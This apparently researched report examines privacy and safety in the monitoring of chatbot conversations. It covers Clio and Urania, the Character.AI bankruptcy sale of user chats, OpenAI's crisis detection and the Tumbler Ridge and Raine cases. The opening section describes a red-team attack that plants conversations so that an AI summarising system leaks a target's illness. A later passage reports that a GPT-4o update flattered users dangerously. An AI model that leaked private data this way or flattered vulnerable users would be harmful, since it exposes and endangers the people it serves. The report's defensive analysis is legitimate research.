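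Both tests involved parties with some stake in the results. Anthropic wrote the rules of the audit, and one of the three researchers who ran the attack works at Google and helped design Urania, a competing system.

### Whether planting conversations is practical

Anthropic judged that an attack using planted conversations was possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It announces the period a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, form a group big enough to keep, and pass both automated and human review.

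Random sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with Claude during a study (an invented figure), and Anthropic samples 250,000 of them, about the number it used for each study in the pilot. An attacker who needs 50 planted conversations in the sample would have to plant about 20,000. The target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of selection, and no amount of planting can improve that. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as it did among 100,000 conversations, the overall chance of success would be:

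0.0025 × 0.02 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

An attacker after one particular person would do better to look elsewhere.

The researchers answer that outside access changes who the attacker might be. Someone working on an approved study, or an acquaintance, could know the study's question and timing in advance. Anthropic did consider the risk of a malicious researcher, and relies on reviewing each study's design and trying it on public conversations first. But it assessed that risk separately from the risk of someone planting conversations, and the researchers worry about one person doing both. They also point out that, by Anthropic's account, malicious users already send Claude conversations on a very large scale. They think the public learns most from an audit that assumes a stronger attacker than seems likely today.

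That is a sound rule for designing a system, even if Anthropic is right about the present risk. When Liu and colleagues introduced Urania in 2025, for example, they also attacked a simplified Clio, and *CLIOPATRA* describes that attack as mostly ineffective. A different attack worked a year later. A failed attack on a privacy system, like a clean red-team result, is strong evidence of safety only if the attack was good.

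The researchers reported their findings to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter limits on access. Better filtering may not be enough, because one version of the attack produced harmless-looking descriptions that still revealed the disease. The researchers did not test these descriptions on human reviewers.

They also think systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google could be vulnerable, but they didn't test any of them. OpenAI's design probably leaks less because it sorts conversations under fixed labels instead of writing free-form descriptions, and it publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users.

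### What a formal guarantee would add, and what it would cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can change the results, even if an attacker wrote most of the others. This limit doesn't depend on whether planting that many conversations is practical.

*CLIOPATRA* tested this by running the attack against Urania with very weak settings. With a privacy budget (ε) of 25, the formal limit allows a result to become about 72 billion times as likely, which is almost no guarantee. The noise still helped. When the attacker named a disease, the answer was right 48% of the time with Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. At an ε of 50, it was right 65% of the time. An attacker who is wrong that often can't be sure of any given answer, but a false rumour about someone's illness can still do damage.

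Noise would also prevent a small disclosure that Anthropic tolerates. Suppose a study sorts 100 conversations by the user's level of frustration and publishes that 70 were low and 29 were medium. Anthropic would withhold the high category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a breach only if it leads to something worse, such as identifying the user.

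Protecting privacy this way reduces detail, and Urania lost detail unevenly. Between its two loosest privacy settings, the number of descriptions fell by 11%, but the share of topics preserved fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the system was dropping certain kinds of conversation altogether, though they could not tell which.

Newer methods lose less information. Chen and colleagues tested how many factual questions about a set of conversations could be answered from each system's published results alone. With an ε of 1, their own system, SHIP, supported correct answers to 63% of the questions, compared with 6% for Urania. Loosening Urania's ε to 10 raised its score only to 7%, which means that much of the loss comes from its short, general descriptions rather than the noise. The comparison favours SHIP because it is designed to answer questions chosen in advance, while Urania is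 meant for open exploration. A company could use SHIP to check whether its chatbot gives teenagers bad advice about food, but it would have to suspect the problem first.

SHIP's published data also made long sequences of subjects within a conversation look shorter than they were, even with an ε of 10. This is a serious weakness for consumer safety, because a company should notice when a conversation drifts from homework to loneliness to self-harm.

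Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the noise, however well it works, protects only what the company publishes. Anthropic's audit was similarly limited, excluding the company's general handling of user data, its internal use of the system and the security of its servers.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. Its users often keep up a role play for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and put its business up for sale.

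The Character.AI asset sale included the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). It also included users' IP addresses, which can help to identify them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that, in the chats, users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about eating disorders, self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and characters had drawn children and adults into explicit sexual exchanges.

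The records also included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. A company might create such scores to find people who need help, but once the scores are stored, a buyer, a thief or a court could use them to pick out those people without reading their chats.

#### What users had been told

Character.AI's privacy policy said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that one of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist, went further when consumer groups tested it, promising that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Perhaps nobody at the company approved that sentence, but a lonely 15-year-old is more likely to have read it than the privacy policy.

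The wording of a company's privacy policy affects how it can sell personal data in bankruptcy. If the company told customers that it would not transfer their data, US law generally requires the sale to fit the policy or go through a review in which an independent ombudsman advises the court. Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for an ombudsman anyway, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. On October 30 the judge declined to require one but encouraged the company to consider it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

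The states had also set nine conditions for handling user data. The company's standard sale contract omitted all nine, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

In mid-November Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm set up in Delaware the day before. Character.AI tried to keep the firm's backer secret, but the judge approved the firm as lead bidder only on condition that the company name the backer. That was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

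By then, 42 attorneys general from both parties were opposing the sale. They objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy. Duncan (2026) adds in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the buyer could ignore users' requests to delete their data, and that nothing would stop it from selling the chats again.

#### The auction

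Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's brand, apps, AI models and adult accounts at a bankruptcy auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), which reports that states are still objecting. Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

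In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. The new owner will run the service, and users will keep their characters and chat histories, which benefits people who would be upset to lose them. The company also describes the buyer as committed to high standards of privacy, but a commitment in a press release is much weaker than a contract term that users or a state could enforce.

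The company now says it will not transfer any account belonging to someone under 18 to the buyer. This is a large concession, and the attorneys general probably deserve much of the credit. The exclusion may still miss many children. If the company relies on the age users gave, the buyer will receive the account of a 14-year-old who registered as an adult. The company also did not say that it would delete the accounts it withholds.

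The bankruptcy court has not yet approved the sale. It has scheduled hearings for December 7 and 8, 2026, and could still add conditions. Jones wants the court to pause until it knows how the company built its models and whether the company had the right to use the data. That question would remain even if the company deleted every chat, because models can memorise parts of their training data, and other researchers have extracted such passages word for word.

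### Shared links and court orders

Stored chats can become public without any failure by the company. In 2025 OpenAI let people who shared a ChatGPT conversation tick a box that allowed search engines to find it. Thousands of conversations appeared in Google's results, some with enough detail to identify the writer, and OpenAI withdrew the option that summer. The users had technically agreed, but many seem to have thought they were only sending a link to a friend.

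Courts can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The order applied for more than four months. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million individual conversations, rather than summaries, with identifying details removed. Removing those details does not always hide who wrote a conversation.

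The order posed little risk to some of OpenAI's business customers because, under their contracts, OpenAI did not store their conversations.

### What would protect a stored conversation

Summarising chats privately does not stop someone who obtains the original logs from reading them. Even if Character.AI had used Clio, or Urania at its strictest setting, to analyse its chats, the same 21 million accounts would still have been for sale.

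Deleting conversations sooner is the surest protection. If a woman talks to a companion app every night for a year, and the app deletes each conversation after 30 days, a buyer or a thief gets about 30 conversations instead of 365. The company could still do the counts it needs before deleting the conversations. It would lose some ability to investigate harms that develop slowly, and families might lose evidence for a lawsuit. Many users also want a companion that remembers them. A company could make a short history the default, especially for children, and let adults choose a longer one.

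Any notes the company makes about its users also need an expiry date. ChatGPT's temporary notes about warning signs seem safer in this respect than a permanent risk score, provided OpenAI deletes them. Deletion also has to cover backups and any copies staff have made for research.

Encryption protects users' chats only if the company doesn't hold the key. Otherwise, the company can hand readable chats to a court or sell them. A chatbot has to read a message to answer it, but the key to the stored history could be kept on the user's phone. A sealed processor, like the one Google uses for its Recorder app, could handle the messages while the chatbot writes its reply. If the company then went bankrupt, it would have little readable chat data to sell.

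Limits on transfer cover conversations that a company keeps in readable form, and they work best when the company sets them before it is short of money. It could promise, in terms that bind any buyer, to ask each user before transferring their chats and to delete the chats of anyone who doesn't answer. Character.AI's sale instead depended on a court order that would transfer the chats without further consent, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). Under the terms signed in November, the company's privacy promises would end the day the sale closed.

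## Does watching real use prevent serious harm?

When a company keeps conversations to study them, thieves, courts or buyers may also obtain them. The benefit should be large enough to justify that risk. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed examples of what aggregate analysis can detect, and most involve networks of accounts that broke its rules.

### What aggregate analysis has caught

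In one case, Clio grouped together a large number of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Tamkin and colleagues report that no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also exposed a network that used one elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role play, and several accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude.

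Clio is well suited to detecting coordinated misuse because the evidence is the similarity between conversations. A request for keywords about garden furniture could come from any small shop, but a thousand accounts making the same request probably have one operator. Rewording each request doesn't hide the pattern, because Clio groups conversations by meaning. A few days' delay in finding the accounts also does little damage.

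Clio can also find errors in safety filters, because a filter tends to make the same mistake many times. The researchers had Claude score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with how often the filters had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to possible mistakes. The filters wrongly flagged CVs and Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group that Clio described as unconstrained role play with sensitive themes. The comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, so it can't reveal a harm that both Claude and the filters overlook.

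These results are useful, but spam and reselling are not serious harms in the sense of death, injury or exploitation. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected dangers before the 2024 US elections, and most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules forbid. Better filters may have prevented something worse, but Tamkin and colleagues did not measure that, and they note that Clio covers only conversations, not what people do afterwards.

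### Why a person in crisis is different

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself within hours. If the company analyses one conversation in 400, hers is probably not in the sample. If it is, the software summarises it in a sentence and groups it with thousands of others. At the end of the week, an analyst learns that conversations about suicide rose by 10%. The company might then improve its crisis replies, which could help somebody next month. But the analyst can't reach the girl, because the system is designed to prevent analysts from identifying users.

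Analysts may never see rarer dangers, because research runs drop small groups and the noise added by differential privacy can hide them. Anthropic keeps small groups when it enforces its rules, but Tamkin and colleagues say the system is still not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

A filter that checks each conversation as it happens can respond to a single message. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which the company said followed its safety guidelines more consistently. When a filter flags a conversation, the product can also show a crisis line, alert a parent or send the conversation to staff, who may close the account or contact the police.

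These responses reduce privacy by different amounts. Software has to process a message to answer it, so switching models reveals nothing to another person. With an alert, a mother learns something her daughter had chosen to tell only a chatbot, and in a staff review, a stranger reads it. Users can also lose privacy without being protected. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that outside testers found ChatGPT often failed to send these alerts.

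### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of three kinds of trouble. These appear to be the latest figures it has published. The last column below gives a rough current estimate, made by applying the 2025 rates to the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in 2026.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week at 1.2 billion |
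|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change these numbers. To catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations, its detectors have to flag some harmless ones too. The company compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI doesn't say how often its own detectors are wrong.

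An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If it flags 0.15% of all users, the true share, t, is:

0.90t + 0.001(1 − t) = 0.0015, so t ≈ 0.06%

Two-thirds of the flagged users would then be false alarms. If the detector instead raised no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases, the true rate would be 0.3%. The published figure therefore fits two true rates that differ by a factor of five. OpenAI may have corrected its estimates for such errors, but it doesn't say so.

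Even a perfect detector would leave the company with a staffing problem. Spending ten minutes a week on each of 1.8 million users would take 300,000 hours, or 7,500 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the team reading disturbing ChatGPT messages as tiny and unable to keep up. A company with few reviewers has to send them only the most alarming cases, so it will miss people whose messages look less urgent than they are.

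### The flagged messages in the Raine case

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges that OpenAI's software detected his crisis and that nobody acted. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm Edelson PC filed for his parents, says the system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm between September 2024 and his death in April 2025, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory also recorded that he was 16. According to the complaint, the system never stopped a conversation.

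The complaint also says that, hours before his mother found him, Adam uploaded a photograph of what he would use to end his life, and that OpenAI's moderation software scored it 0% for self-harm. Software that judges each picture alone can miss a danger that months of earlier messages make obvious. A rule that counted flags over several weeks would have had a better chance of detecting the danger. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had sometimes failed to block content, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

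OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years. This doesn't contradict the allegation about the flags, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help while the company alerts no one who could provide it. Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved Adam, but it would have told his parents about a danger they say they discovered only by searching his devices after he died.

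### The account OpenAI banned before a school shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI decided not to tell the police about a user. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They banned it for breaking the rules, but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the account was flagged for "furtherance of violent activities."

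In February 2026 the account's owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard, about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated what to do, and some had urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities.

The detector flagged the attacker's account about eight months before the attack, so the failure came later, when the company judged how serious the finding was. The ban didn't end the person's use of ChatGPT. O'Leary admits that OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police had named the attacker, although it had a system for spotting banned users who return.

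OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so that it can refer users to the police even if they don't mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary says the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. The lower threshold will also lead to more reports of novelists and of angry people who would never hurt anyone. OpenAI had defended its earlier, narrower policy by saying that broader alerts could cause unintended harm. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, also argues against simply reporting more users, and calls for companies to be more open about how they handle such cases.

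Disclosure has been slow. British Columbia filed a lawsuit in California in September, when its attorney general said OpenAI would not give the province the shooter's chats (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). On December 5, The Canadian Press reported that a California judge had ordered the conversations made public (*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Until outsiders can read them, they can't judge whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable given what the reviewers saw.

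### What outside researchers could learn from Claude's users

Outsiders could check what a company says about its users if they could study the same data. In a pilot, Anthropic let three groups do this, using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 for each study. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

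Anthropic withheld or edited some of the group descriptions before handing them over. Anthropic gives the shares in its appendix.

| Team | Subject | Groups withheld or edited | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 3.0% |

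The withheld material described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic shared most descriptions of what people were trying to do, including prohibited things. This is a sensible limit for public data, but it means an outside team could learn that people sought prohibited help without learning why the safeguards failed.

The Oxford figures exclude one question, which Anthropic removed completely because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. Anthropic's own staff avoid such mistakes by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams had to practise on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic, so some questions that worked there gave misleading results for Claude's users.

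The most serious error for a study of harm comes from questions that require Claude to name a problem in every conversation. Anthropic illustrates the general fault with an invented question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might record that a person who asks for book recommendations dislikes running, because they seem to prefer sitting down. The system's instructions make this worse by telling Claude to slightly prefer groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic recommends first selecting the relevant conversations with a separate classifier, then counting them in fixed categories.

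The pilot left out business customers and companies that build their own products on Claude, so it included no other companies' companion apps. None of the three teams set out to measure whether users came to harm. Oxford's study came closest. Its early results link warmth from Claude to users being more positive, and refusals from Claude to users pushing back. These are associations, and Claude inferred both its own behavior and the users' from the same text. Cheerful people may also get warmer replies.

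### Asking users to donate their conversations

Researchers can avoid depending on the company's summaries by asking people to share their own chats. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*, by researchers at New York University, argues for this method, which they call data donation. Its great advantage is that researchers can also ask the donors questions. They could learn that a man who talked to a companion app every night had stopped seeing his friends, even if he never mentioned it in his chats.

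| | Anthropic's pilot | Data donation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Users had accepted Anthropic's terms, and the coding users had also agreed to let it use their data to improve its models | Each person agrees to a stated research purpose |
| Detail | Descriptions and counts of groups | Whole conversations, which researchers can link to survey answers |
| Bias | Random samples, but only of consumer accounts | Donors may differ from other users in ways nobody can measure |
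| Change over time | A single period, with no way to follow a person | Researchers can return to the same people |

The bias can be severe. People may withhold the conversations that matter most because they are ashamed of them, while those who believe a chatbot hurt them may be especially willing to take part. *DelusionEval* relied on the second group, so it can show how conversations go wrong but not how often.

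Making it easy to donate chats improves the sample, because each extra instruction drives some people away. Researchers can build a browser tool that copies chats, but it is expensive and nearly useless on phones, and a company might threaten to sue. The New York University team therefore wants AI companies to add a simple way to donate.

They also argue, too optimistically, that chatbots avoid a privacy problem of social media, where a donated feed contains other people's posts. A user who asks a chatbot for advice about a violent husband or a suicidal son reveals private details about him that he hasn't agreed to share. Researchers would need to remove such details, which is difficult in long conversations.

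### What it would take to show that monitoring reduces harm

No published study appears to show that monitoring conversations, whether in aggregate or one at a time, has reduced deaths, injuries or other serious harm to users. The best evidence is indirect. In April 2025 OpenAI learned from usage data and complaints that its GPT-4o update was flattering people dangerously, and it withdrew the update within days. That almost certainly reduced the number of vulnerable people exposed to the fault, but nobody counted how many people the update hurt or how many the withdrawal protected.

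To find out whether monitoring conversations prevents serious harm, a study has to measure what happens to people outside the chat, using surveys, interviews or medical records. Counting flagged conversations isn't enough. If teenagers learn that a message about suicide may alert their parents, some will stop writing such messages or switch to another app, and the count would fall even if the danger stayed the same or grew.

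It also needs a fair comparison. Researchers could ask adult volunteers to name a friend, then randomly assign half of them to a system that contacts the friend after a serious warning sign. The other half would get the usual crisis messages. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

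Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who come to harm. If 2% of the volunteers would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, and the alerts reduced this to 1.6%, the study would need about 17,300 people in each group. If the study measured deaths instead, and the alerts reduced them from 0.1% to 0.08%, it would need about 352,000 people in each group.

Few researchers could recruit so many people on their own, but OpenAI's estimates imply that more than a million of its users show signs of suicidal planning each week. OpenAI has worked with outsiders on such research before. Its *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents an analysis of ChatGPT use alongside the four-week randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab. That trial was large enough to study loneliness but far too small for suicide attempts.

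Many ethics boards would be uneasy about withholding a promising safeguard from people at risk. A company could instead compare two safeguards, or introduce a new one region by region in random order and compare outcomes in regions that have it with those still waiting. Researchers could use regional hospital figures without recruiting volunteers, but most patients in those figures would never have triggered an alert, so even a large benefit could be hard to detect.

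Any study should also count the harm that monitoring causes. A false alarm could bring armed police to someone's door, or reveal to a violent father what his son had confided to a chatbot. If alerts prevented some suicide attempts but scared many other people out of asking for help, a study that followed only the people who triggered alerts would miss most of the harm.
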